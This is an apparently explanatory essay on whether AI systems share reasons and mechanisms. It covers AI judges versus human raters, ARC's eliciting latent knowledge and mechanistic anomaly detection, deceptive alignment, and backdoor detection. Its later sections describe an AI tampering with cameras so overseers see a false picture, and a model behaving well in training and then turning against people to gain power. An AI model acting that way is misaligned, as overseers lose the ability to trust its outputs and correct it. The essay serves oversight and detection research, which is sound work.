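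This is a small example of causal abstraction. The translation maps some neurons to the step "the left pair matches", and swapping those neurons must always have the same effect as changing that step. To show that two networks share a mechanism, a tester would need to find neurons in each that pass this test for the same algorithm.

If the left pair matches in half of all inputs, a random swap changes the result for the left pair only half the time. In the other half, the answer should stay the same, so neurons that have no effect on the answer would still score 50%. Testers should therefore report a separate score for the swaps that ought to change the answer.

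Within a single network, researchers can also compare the parts that different inputs rely on. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) listed the 1% of units that mattered most for sums written in numerals and the 1% that mattered most for sums written in words. It measured overlap as the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap with numerals averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, compared with about 0.005 for two random lists. Across 13 models, those with more overlap tended to do better at sums in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), though the trend for Italian was not statistically significant. These correlations don't prove that sharing units caused the better results. The method also can't compare two models directly, because their units don't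 correspond.

### When several algorithms pass

A network may pass the swapping test for more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

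The network was so small that the researchers could try every possibility. They found 85 circuits, or subsets of the network, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. Starting instead from two algorithms, they found that the network matched both perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

The number of circuits is perhaps less alarming than it sounds. A circuit passes if it can do the job alone, just as either fault may be enough for a rejection, but passing doesn't show that the network normally depends on that circuit. The result for the two algorithms is more serious, because both passed the kind of test meant to show which steps the network goes through.

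Networks trained on up to four tasks at once had fewer possible explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity, while larger networks had many more. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving any part out. They accept that toy networks may not be representative, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger ones should show why.

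An explanation that correctly predicts what a network will do, and how to change it, may be good enough for many purposes even if other explanations also fit. This defence works for someone who wants to control one network, but it is weaker for someone who claims that two networks share a mechanism, since each might also match an algorithm that the other doesn't. To support that claim, the tester needs to list the rival algorithms they tried that failed for both networks.

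### Limits on the translation

Testers rarely know in advance which neurons carry a piece of information, so they usually train a map that rearranges the network's internal states until swaps between inputs produce the predicted answers. They then score the map on new pairs of inputs. Sutter and colleagues proved that an arbitrarily complicated map can match any network to any algorithm, assuming, among other things, that every layer keeps all the information about the input and that the network gives the right answers.

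A map can achieve this by computing the answer itself. Someone with a large enough codebook could "translate" any reviewer's thoughts into a character count by looking up each ad and writing down its length, but the count would come from the codebook. Sutter and colleagues found something like this in the task with two pairs. Their most complicated maps scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

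Several restrictions deal with the problem, at least in part:

- **Linear maps only.** A linear map can't do much computing of its own. In language models, the scores of linear maps followed the model's actual ability more closely as training went on. Even so, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.
- **A limit on complexity.** The tester can report scores for maps of increasing complexity and train the same maps on an untrained network. A high score means little if the untrained network also gets one.
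- **New material.** In one experiment on sentences like the one about John and Mary, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another. The score was low, so the map had apparently memorised how to handle particular names.

The last two restrictions don't assume that information is stored in any particular way, so a tester can use them even where linear maps would be too narrow. None of the three restrictions excludes the rival algorithms in the XOR network, which was small enough for the researchers to find them without complicated maps.

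### A test protocol

The following procedure combines these precautions. It compares two systems by their overlap score, which is the number of edits that flip both verdicts divided by the number that flip at least one.

1. **Choose the variables, foils and edits in advance.** Write them down, together with the score that would count as a match. Fix the prompts too.
2. **Match on verdicts.** Collect inputs on which the two systems agree, with a fair number for each verdict, and report how many inputs this excluded. A high overlap on the 10% of cases where two systems agree would not mean much.
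3. **Edit one feature at a time, then several together.** The joint edits are needed to find features that are each sufficient for the verdict. Add control edits of similar size that change something irrelevant, and ask people who don't know the purpose of the test whether the edited inputs read naturally.
4. **Retest each system against itself.** Language models can give different answers to the same input. Suppose two systems share a rule exactly, but each flips only 90% of the time when it should, and never when it shouldn't. Both flip on 81% of the relevant edits and at least one flips on 99%, so their expected overlap is about 0.82. A system compared with itself would score the same, and 0.82 is then the most that anyone could expect from a comparison.
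5. **Compare people with people.** If a judge model has an overlap of 0.60 with an expert, and two experts have an overlap of 0.62 with each other, the model is about as close to the expert as a colleague would be. If the experts' overlap is 0.80, the model probably uses different reasons. People remember what they have read, so each person should see only one version of an input, or see the versions weeks apart.
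6. **If internal access is available, add swaps.** Test at least one rival algorithm, use an untrained network as a control, and score the maps on new material.
7. **Report the uncertainty.** If 60 of 100 independent inputs show an effect, the 95% margin is about 10 percentage points either way, and it takes 400 inputs to halve it. Different edits of one ad are not independent, so the tester should calculate the margin by resampling whole ads together with all their edits. When no edit reveals a difference, the result is still only a bound: after 74 independent random edits without a disagreement, the two systems could still disagree on about 4% of such edits.

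## When an AI judge agrees with people, does it share their reasons?

On some tasks, judge models now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) asked three people to compare 1,994 answers with reference answers and score each as right, partly right or wrong, then gave 54 language models the same task. The average kappa between pairs of people was 0.801, and half of the models agreed with the people at about that level or slightly above it.

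Several newer studies also compare the reasons that people and AI judges give, and the reasons usually match less well than the verdicts. But people who agree on a verdict often give different reasons for it too, so a judge's score for reasons means little until we know how a person would score. Because these studies compare stated reasons, none shows by itself that a judge's verdicts depend on the same features as people's, as operative-reason match requires.

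### Counting shared reasons

Wang and colleagues, who reported that two OpenAI models preferred the same ads for different reasons, devised a score for comparing reasons called Rationale Consistency. They started from HelpSteer3, a collection in which experts read two responses to a request, say which is better and explain why. GPT-5 turned the experts' comments on each pair into a checklist of separate, concrete points, leaving out vague remarks. The test has 1,000 pairs of responses, each with three to seven points.

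The judge under test reads the request and both responses, lists five reasons in order of importance, and gives a verdict. Another model then compares the five reasons with the checklist. It scores each match from 0, if the judge missed the point, contradicted it or made it too vaguely, to 1, if the judge made the same point with the same evidence. Each reason can match only one point, so a broad remark such as "B follows the instructions better" can't earn credit several times. If comparison k has H_k human points, and the best one-to-one matching gives a total of S_k, then over N comparisons

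Rationale Consistency = (1/N) × Σ (S_k / H_k)

This is the average share of the human points that the judge also made. Extra reasons don't lower this share, but the judge gives only five reasons, so it can't fully match a checklist of six or seven points.

In the case of the ads, the checklist had four points.

| Point on the human checklist | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected ads never name the product, "Tips" | matched | missed |
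| The rejected ads use hashtags, which don't suit ads | missed | missed |
| The rejected ads exceed 100 characters | matched | missed |
| The preferred ads leave out the idea of playing in advance | matched | missed |
| Score | 3/4 | 0/4 |

o3-mini's praise for the heading "Under 100 Characters" earned it no credit for the third point. The fourth point is a criticism of the ads the expert preferred, so it can't have been a reason for preferring them. The checklists record the faults that people noticed in either response, and a judge could notice the same faults but weigh them differently.

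Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored only about 0.4. Models with more accurate verdicts generally matched more of the human points. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) found a similar trend in essay marking, where models whose scores were closer to a human rater's wrote explanations closer in meaning to the rater's. So agreement on verdicts is some evidence of agreement on stated reasons. But there were large exceptions. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, yet its Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was also about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but had much lower Rationale Consistency.

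These differences don't seem to come from the model that did the matching, because the scores hardly changed when DeepSeek-R1 did it instead. The models also ranked in a similar order (correlation 0.85) on 207 comparisons of creative writing with comments by different people.

Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to describe judges that give the right verdict for the wrong reasons. AI safety researchers usually mean something stronger by the term, that a model has a goal of its own and behaves as its developers want during training so that they won't change that goal. A judge that relies on a heading instead of counting characters needn't have a hidden goal.

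### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

Developers often use a judge's scores to train other models, so they may want to train the judge to look for the right things. Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models as judges in two ways. In the first, the reward was 1 if the verdict matched the experts' and 0 otherwise. In the second, they multiplied this number by a score for the reasons, so a right verdict with poor reasons got a low reward and a wrong verdict still got 0, however good its reasons were.

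The score for a judge's reasons depends on their order. Suppose the checklist has four points and two of the judge's reasons match points on it. If the matching reasons are first and third on the judge's list, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If they are fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16. A judge therefore does better to put its most important reasons first.

| Judge | Rationale Consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale Consistency, creative writing |
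|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

During training, both methods earned nearly the same reward for verdicts, but the judge trained only on verdicts gave reasons less like people's than before. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Such praise almost disappeared with the combined reward.

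The rise from 0.25 to 0.37 is limited evidence of improvement, because the training rewarded something very close to the score that rose. On creative writing, where both the subject and the annotators were new, the judge barely improved. The effect on verdicts is more informative. On two other tests of judges, the smaller model's average accuracy was 82.9% with the combined reward and 76.8% with the verdict reward, and the larger model's was 84.6% and 80.3%. Wang and colleagues also used the larger judges to train another model, which scored 69% on a test of creative writing when trained with the combined-reward judge and 62% with the verdict-reward judge.

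So learning to give the experts' reasons seems to have changed the verdicts too, though some of the change may have come from the checklist giving the judge more information than a single right-or-wrong signal could. But when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that didn't match the reasons it gave. A model can evidently learn to write the reasons experts would give without basing its verdict on them.

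### How often do people share reasons?

It is hard to tell whether a score of 0.4 is low, because Wang and colleagues report no figure for how well one person's reasons would match another's. Their checklists are also a demanding standard, because each one merges comments from several evaluators. In one example, a user claims that a British minister admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The checklist has three faults in the worse response: an unsupported claim about another minister, a failure to rebut the user's story, and an irrelevant discussion of metaphor. One of the three evaluators had mentioned only the unsupported claim. That evaluator would score 1/3 against the checklist, below the best models' average, despite having helped to write it. One example can't establish how well people would score in general, but it shows that we shouldn't expect a score of 1.

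Other studies have the same gap. Beesetty found that native speakers and an AI inspector agreed on which answers were wrong but not on why. However, the study had only one reviewer per language, so no two people judged the same answer.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) do compare models with people in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. They took 500 short moral cases from an existing collection, 100 from each of five areas, and had three people judge each case. In three of the areas, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list. For an everyday wrong, for example, they could pick one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect.

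Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority's verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of cases, and two people agreed with each other on 88.1%. These figures don't show that the models agreed with people as well as people do, because the majority verdict of three people is steadier than one person's and so easier to match. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives an example in which models appeared to beat the human level when they were compared with the average of three raters, while each rater was compared with another single rater. When both were compared with the same reference, the models scored slightly below the human level.

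Machidon and colleagues measured agreement on reasons between pairs of individuals. Where annotators could choose several principles, the score is the overlap between their choices, calculated like the overlap score for edits. Otherwise, it is the share of cases in which both made the same choice.

| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality: principles | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
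| Duties: principles | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Duties: what is wrong or right with the excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Justice: kind of reason | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

In everyday morality, the overlap is 0.350 between a person and a model and 0.420 between two people, so the shortfalls from complete overlap are 0.65 and 0.58. In justice, the shortfalls are 0.35 and 0.27. Across the four rows, the overlap between a person and a model is 83% to 89% of the overlap between two people. Much of the shortfall between a person and a model therefore also appears between two people. Machidon and colleagues are right that agreement on verdicts isn't agreement on moral grounds, but by the same measure, their annotators didn't fully agree with each other on grounds either.

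The true gap may be even smaller for the best models, because the scores for a person and a model combine the three frontier models with four open ones, some much less accurate, and may include cases where the verdicts differed. *Beyond Agreement* (Cotoranu, 2026), a small study of cybersecurity explanations, found that two human experts' justifications varied more than those of two language models, even when the experts gave the same rating.

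However, Machidon and colleagues found a systematic difference that averages can hide. In the cases about duties, someone gives an excuse for not doing something, and the annotator decides whether the excuse is reasonable. People's most common reason was that the excuse was irrelevant (37.9% of choices), while frontier models' was that something was morally wrong (57.0%). In one case, a driver says they needn't pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All the people and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant and all the models called it morally wrong. In the cases about everyday morality, frontier models chose respect more often than people did, while people more often chose honesty and promise-keeping.

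So people differ from one another in various ways, while models tend to differ from people in the same way. The last column of the table fits this pattern, since two frontier models overlap more than two people do in every row. Replacing three human judges with three models would probably narrow the range of considerations behind a verdict, and the models might also make the same mistakes as one another.

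A similar difference in emphasis appears in reviews of scientific papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of 300 submissions to a machine learning conference. Both often criticised the evidence, the theory and the clarity of the writing. But the AI reviews had more complaints about too few comparisons with existing methods, while the human reviews had more about the computing resources required.

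How a study counts matches also affects the result. In *HEART* (2026), people and judge models chose the better of two replies to someone in distress. Where they chose the same reply, the themes in their explanations matched in 68% of cases. This figure counts a theme as a match when neither side mentioned it, and a long list of rarely mentioned themes would raise such a score.

### How often does a judge repeat its own reasons?

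A judge whose reasons change each time it evaluates the same text can't reliably match a person's reasons. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four judge models check AI-written performance reviews and career statements against a list of yes-or-no questions. For every text, each judge wrote a justification and an answer to each question 90 times, with settings meant to minimize randomness. On average, the judges repeated their answers more than 99% of the time. To see whether they also repeated their justifications, Shergadwala grouped those that cited the same evidence and measured the share in the largest group.

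| Question | Justifications in the largest group |
|---|---|
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | 19% |
| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | 83% |
| Does the review give at least two project examples? | 96% |
| Does the review use a specific phrase about growth? | 99% |

The first figure needs careful interpretation because the method treats "185 words" and "192 words" as different reasons. Both numbers are under 200, so a judge that gives different numbers at different times may be acting on the same reason, that the text looks short enough. The variation does show that the judge didn't count the words reliably, since at most one of the numbers is right. Shergadwala recommends leaving such checks to ordinary code.

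The second figure has a similar explanation. A judge might cite the verb "transform" in one run and "lead" in another to show that a statement is action-oriented. If either verb is enough for a "yes", the judge is only choosing a different example. When there is just one phrase to quote, the judges nearly always quote it. These results are therefore better evidence that readers shouldn't rely on the details of a justification than that the reasons behind the judges' verdicts kept changing.

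### Checking reasons against a known fault

People's reasons aren't always the best standard, because people can be wrong. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) uses a task in which a good reason is easier to identify. It contains 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. Both modules in a pair implement the same specification, but one has a fault that shows up in simulation. Twelve models reviewed the modules one at a time, giving a verdict and a short explanation for each.

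The models correctly flagged buggy modules 1,309 times. Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checked whether each explanation named the real defect, and a third model settled their disagreements. They found that 94% did. Another 50 explanations described a defect that didn't exist, and a person who checked those 50 agreed with that verdict on 48. Both judges were also among the twelve reviewers, and each graded models from its own company more favorably, by up to 9 percentage points.

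This is the most favourable evidence that judges that reach the right verdict can also give a good reason for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 named the real defect every time they flagged a buggy module. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, flagging 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explaining only 41% of them. It also rejected 41% of the correct modules, and a reviewer that rejects so much will reject many buggy modules without noticing the bugs.

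Stronger models sometimes did this too. In one module, a reset signal could take effect at any time, although the specification allowed changes only on a clock tick. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module, but because of a legal construction, and neither mentioned the reset. An engineer who relied on their output would have changed a harmless line and left the bug in place.

### Putting the reason before the verdict

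Mahmud's reviewers gave their verdicts before their explanations. A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation that comes after a verdict can't have influenced that verdict. Some of the models, however, also reasoned in hidden text before they answered. In 15 responses, the explanation contradicted the verdict. For instance, Gemma 4 31B declared a module correct, then worked through its logic and concluded that it was buggy.

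In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judge models in several languages, about two-thirds of the explanations for wrong verdicts still supported the verdict. Readers therefore can't spot most wrong verdicts just by checking whether the explanation supports the verdict.

Mahmud asked the models to give the reason first and to trace the circuit step by step. Three models improved by 11 to 16 percentage points. He then tested each change separately on those three models to find out which was responsible. Their average accuracy was as follows.

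| | Short explanation | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 73.5% | 72.2% |
| Reason first | 81.4% | 86.7% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning after the verdict made the explanations about three times as long but didn't help. Putting even a short explanation before the verdict raised accuracy by about 8 points, and step-by-step reasoning helped further only when it also came before the verdict. When the models reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, all 15 contradictions disappeared and the models got those cases right.

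The gain came mainly from fewer false alarms. GPT-4.1 rejected 19% of the correct modules, down from 59%. But it also missed more bugs (8.8%, up from 1.8%), as did GPT-4.1 mini (14.0%, up from 2.6%). Most of the other models, several of which already reasoned at length before answering, changed little.

A tester can control the order of the output, so this experiment gives more evidence about causes than a comparison of explanations does. Changing the order changed the verdicts, so what the models wrote first must have affected at least some of those verdicts. The particular fault a model cites may still be a rationalization rather than the cause of its verdict.

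Better reasoning also doesn't always lead to better verdicts. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to predict how the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 22 freedom of expression cases. When the prompt included an expert's guide to the steps of the legal analysis, law students rated the model's reasoning more thorough (4.45 out of 5, up from 3.95). But the model predicted 17 rulings correctly with the guide and 18 without it. Someone who always predicted a violation would also have got 17 right, so on these cases agreement with the court is almost no evidence of legal reasoning.

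### Removing the fault

To find out whether a fault that a judge names affected its verdict, a tester has to remove that fault. In the toll booth case, the tester could replace the theft with a harmless but equally irrelevant excuse, such as the colour of the car. A model that rejected the original excuse only because theft is wrong would accept the new one.

One of Machidon and colleagues' cases comes close to this. Someone says they needn't walk the dog soon because they walked it yesterday. All three people rejected the excuse as irrelevant. Several models also rejected it, but again called it morally wrong, although nobody had stolen anything. Perhaps these models would reject any irrelevant excuse, as people do, but use the label "morally wrong" more loosely. If so, their stated reasons would differ from people's more than their operative reasons do.

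Mahmud's pairs allow a rough version of the test, because each buggy module has a correct partner. GPT-4.1 named the real defect in 103 of the 114 buggy modules, but it judged both modules correctly in only 46 pairs. So in at least 57 pairs it named the real defect in the buggy module and also rejected the correct one. The defect may still have been one of several causes that were each enough for it to reject the buggy module. The modules in each pair also differ in more than the defect, since most of the buggy ones are a language model's attempts to implement the specification.

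A second set of 50 pairs avoids that problem. Each buggy module is a copy of the correct one with a single small change, such as a swapped operator. GPT-4.1 rejected 49 of the buggy copies, but it also rejected 23 of the originals, so in at least 22 pairs it would have rejected the module with or without the bug. Claude Haiku 5.5 also rejected 49 of the buggy copies but only 2 of the originals, so the bug changed its verdict in at least 47 pairs. Mahmud didn't check the explanations for this set, and no people reviewed the modules, so the results can't show whether the models share human reviewers' reasons. They do show that two judges can reject the same number of buggy modules even though the bug changes one judge's verdict far more often than the other's.

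A tester could treat the ads in the same way. If o3-mini stopped preferring the winning ads when the tester deleted the heading "Under 100 Characters", the heading would have made a difference to its verdict. If it still preferred them, the tester could leave the heading in place and lengthen the ads past the limit. A judge that counts characters should then penalize the ads, unlike one that relies on the heading.

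## Can an overseer tell when a familiar output has an unfamiliar cause?

The tests described so far compare two systems, or compare a system with a rule. An overseer often has only one model and an output that looks good, and needs to know whether the output looks good for the usual reason.

### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. A diamond sits in a vault watched by cameras. Given a plan for guarding the vault, a model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner looks for a plan for which the model predicts that the cameras will show the diamond still in place.

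The model may predict that picture because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will interfere with the cameras or swap the diamond for a fake. If interference is easier than guarding the diamond, a search for plans that lead to good pictures will tend to find plans that interfere. The same could happen wherever people judge a plan by its predicted measurements.

A model that correctly predicts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it probably represents the tampering somewhere in its internal states. ARC calls extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". An obvious approach is to train a second program, a reporter, to read those states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People would supply the training answers.

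Two very different reporters would do well in that training: a direct translator, which reports what the model takes to be true, and a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and reports that.

| What happens | Cameras show | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | diamond | "yes" | "yes" |
| A thief takes it and leaves the cameras alone | empty vault | "no" | "no" |
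| A thief takes it and the cameras show a false picture | diamond | "no" | "yes" |

When people can check the facts, their beliefs are true, so the reporters give the same answers and earn the same score. The reporters differ only when the cameras mislead people, who then can't supply the right answer. If such a case got into the training data, someone would wrongly label it "yes" and the human simulator would score higher. By contrast, a manager comparing the length and hashtag reviewers could tell which verdict was correct on an ad where they disagreed.

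### Looking for the usual cause

Paul Christiano proposes a different approach in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Instead of asking a reporter what is true, the overseer checks whether the model's prediction has its normal cause. This is mechanistic anomaly detection, and it has three steps:

1. **Gather trusted cases.** Collect cases in which the model predicts a picture of the diamond and people are sure that the diamond really stayed in the vault.
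2. **Find what accounts for the output.** Work out how the model produces that prediction in the trusted cases.
3. **Check the new case.** When the model predicts the same picture in a new case, test whether the same account covers it. If not, raise an alarm.

For the second step, Christiano wants an explanation in terms of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the inputs it receives. Saying that the model predicts a steady picture because its developers trained it to match reality isn't enough, because that would also explain a correct prediction of a false picture. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. Nobody has to understand the explanation, as long as a program can test whether it applies.

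Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same, but the usual explanation for it no longer applies, because the diamond's atoms didn't stay in place. Christiano thinks that explanation would fail even if the replica matched the diamond atom for atom. Normally the arrangement of atoms lasts because small disturbances can't change it, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave it unchanged. If the diamond kept appearing on camera for exactly the normal reason, Christiano suggests, we could conclude that nobody had stolen it.

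The general version starts with a function f that gives a number for each input, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear. On the trusted cases f varies around an average, E[f], for reasons that the explanation captures. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

those same reasons account for. Suppose f averages 70 out of 100 on the trusted cases and varies with the strength of the lock. If a vault with a weak lock gets a score of 95, the lock can't account for the extra 25 points.

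Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, so it can flag an input that the model processes normally and miss an ordinary-looking one that the model processes abnormally. Christiano suggests practising on cases such as a language model saying "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. Given many examples of the model saying "yes" because it took the first statement to be true, a detector should be able to pick out a "yes" that is due only to the second.

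### Can different causes always be told apart?

The plan assumes that when two mechanisms are different enough, some fast procedure can tell which one produced an output. Christiano's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (ARC, 2022) examines this assumption with an example about prime numbers.

Fermat's test for whether a number n is prime picks a random whole number a below n and divides aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Primes always pass, and most other numbers fail within a few tries. But a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a factor of 561. Primes pass for a different reason, since they have no smaller factors for this to depend on.

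A better test, known as Rabin–Miller, checks intermediate results. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves 1, so the square of 67 also leaves 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave 1, so 561 isn't prime. Rabin–Miller takes little more work than Fermat's test.

There is a fast method for separating the two mechanisms, so the example doesn't refute the assumption. But knowing Fermat's test helps little in finding that method, and mathematicians had no fast method until the 1970s. Similarly, training could produce an excellent predictor without producing any way to tell when it predicts a false picture.

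When he wrote, Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same output and no known fast procedure can tell them apart. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the assumption is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. The assumption is a claim about all computations, and counterexamples are hard to look for when "distinct mechanisms" has no exact definition.

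If the assumption is false, the problem also affects other methods. A reporter can't learn to recognise tampering if no efficient procedure can, however much its training rewards honesty. People who study the model's internals would face the same limit, and would need either some further fact about tampering or cameras so secure that guarding the diamond is easier than tampering with them.

### What counts as the usual reason?

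David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, raises a more basic difficulty in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). Suppose a thief attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, which never happened in the trusted cases. The AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place. Matolcsi doubts that any definition of the usual reason for the diamond staying in the vault would include this case and still exclude tampering.

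Matolcsi expects false alarms even when a thief merely brings a new type of drill, though his former colleagues thought it would take something stranger to cause one. In a reply to another of his essays, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), one of these colleagues named false alarms among the three objections that worried them most.

ARC proposes to detect tampering by testing what happens when some of the AI's actions are removed, because half-finished tampering tends to leave inconsistent evidence. If we remove half the actions from an honest plan, the thief may get the diamond, but all the cameras will show the same thing. If we remove half the actions from a plan to tamper with two cameras, one may show the diamond and the other an empty vault. However, a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets, so a detector would need a clever way to search them. The method can also raise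 false alarms. If a thief attacks the cameras and the AI defends them, removing half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras undefended, so the cameras will disagree even though the AI was honest.

Christiano also hopes to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only to protect a goal of its own. Matolcsi objects that such a model may behave well in training and later turn on people for the same reason, that each was the best way to gain power at the time. If "the usual reason" is defined broadly enough to include this motive, the detector will find no change, but if it is defined narrowly, the detector will flag harmless novelties.

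Kant's prudent merchant has a constant motive of this kind. If he starts to overcharge when nobody would find out, he is still acting from self-interest, but he no longer faces the risk of discovery that kept his price fair. Christiano's response is similar. In training, the model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it acts against its developers, its answers vary with what would help its plan.

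This answer works only if the explanation includes the risk of discovery. That risk never changed in the trusted cases, so a method that looked only for what varied with the answers would miss it. The model may also have done small, unnoticed harm in the trusted cases, in which case some of its bad behaviour would count as normal. Matolcsi allows that a suitable definition may exist, but he sees no reason to assume that one must.

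ARC often studies an easier problem that avoids these questions of definition. A slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one solve the same tasks, and an anomaly is any case where the fast model does something the slow one wouldn't. The detector has to be as fast as the untrusted model, so it can't run the slow one and compare. Matolcsi is pessimistic here as well. A strong chess network and an exhaustive search through all possible games often choose the same move, but he can't imagine which parts of the network would correspond to which parts of the search.

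### Models with two ways of answering

Researchers have tried simpler detectors on models trained to reach answers in two different ways. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions that mention a character, such as whether Alice thinks a city has more than a certain number of people. The models learned to answer as accurately as they could when the character was Alice, and to use a rule of thumb that is often but not always right when it was Bob.

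EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, reported that a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95 in an earlier version with only these two names. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case, so guessing gives 0.5. But a detector could get a perfect score just by detecting whether the name was Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind. They took the trusted cases from the easiest quarter of the questions, using four of the Alice-like names, and the test cases from the hardest quarter, using 12 other names of each kind.

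Most detectors recorded the model's internal activity on the trusted cases and measured how much its activity on each new case differed. Among detectors trained only on trusted cases, the best averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. One that also used the full set of test cases, unlabeled, averaged 0.94 and 0.79.

Johnston and colleagues also scored the detectors separately on the questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. On these, the detector that analyzed the test cases together scored 0.93 on Mistral and 0.81 on Llama, compared with 0.96 and 0.77 where the answers differ. So a detector can sometimes find a difference behind identical answers, but it is less clear that it finds the rule of thumb itself. The model has to register which kind of name is in its input to select an answer, and the detectors may be responding to that.

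The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the average score over all detectors, followed by the best score.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.49 / 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.74 |

No detector worked on every task. Llama's low scores on city populations may be partly due to a flaw in the data, since the right answer was "yes" in all the easy Alice cases and "no" in all the hard ones. Mistral scored high on the same task, so the flaw doesn't always prevent detection. The failure on sentiment is clearer, because the models had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name and the average detector still did no better than guessing.

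The best scores are also higher than an overseer should expect in practice, because an overseer who doesn't know which outputs are abnormal can't tell which detector is working. Using several at once may not help much, since the detectors based on internal activity mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better tests.

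### Tracing an output to trusted cases

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask whether the trusted cases can explain a new output. They make many copies of the model with slightly altered weights and measure how well each copy does on the trusted inputs. They also measure how strongly each copy still favours the original model's answer to the new input. If the new answer relies on the same parts of the model as the trusted ones, alterations that weaken one should weaken the others. The score is

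average, over trusted inputs z, of the correlation between loss(z) and loss(x)

where x is the new input and the loss is a measure of error. For x, the error is measured against the model's own answer, because the overseer may not know the right one. A low score suggests an unusual cause.

They tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model give a chosen output whenever the input contains a certain trigger. An image network might label a picture "airplane" because it shows wings, or because someone has added a checkerboard pattern. A defence scores 1 if it blocks a fully effective backdoor without reducing ordinary accuracy, and 0.5 if it changes nothing. Across 25 combinations of image dataset and backdoor, the method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence.

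Those figures are for networks trained on data in which 5% of the images carried the trigger. When only 0.1% did, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers also chose the alarm threshold that gave the best result, both for their method and for rival detectors, which is possible only if you already know which inputs are bad.

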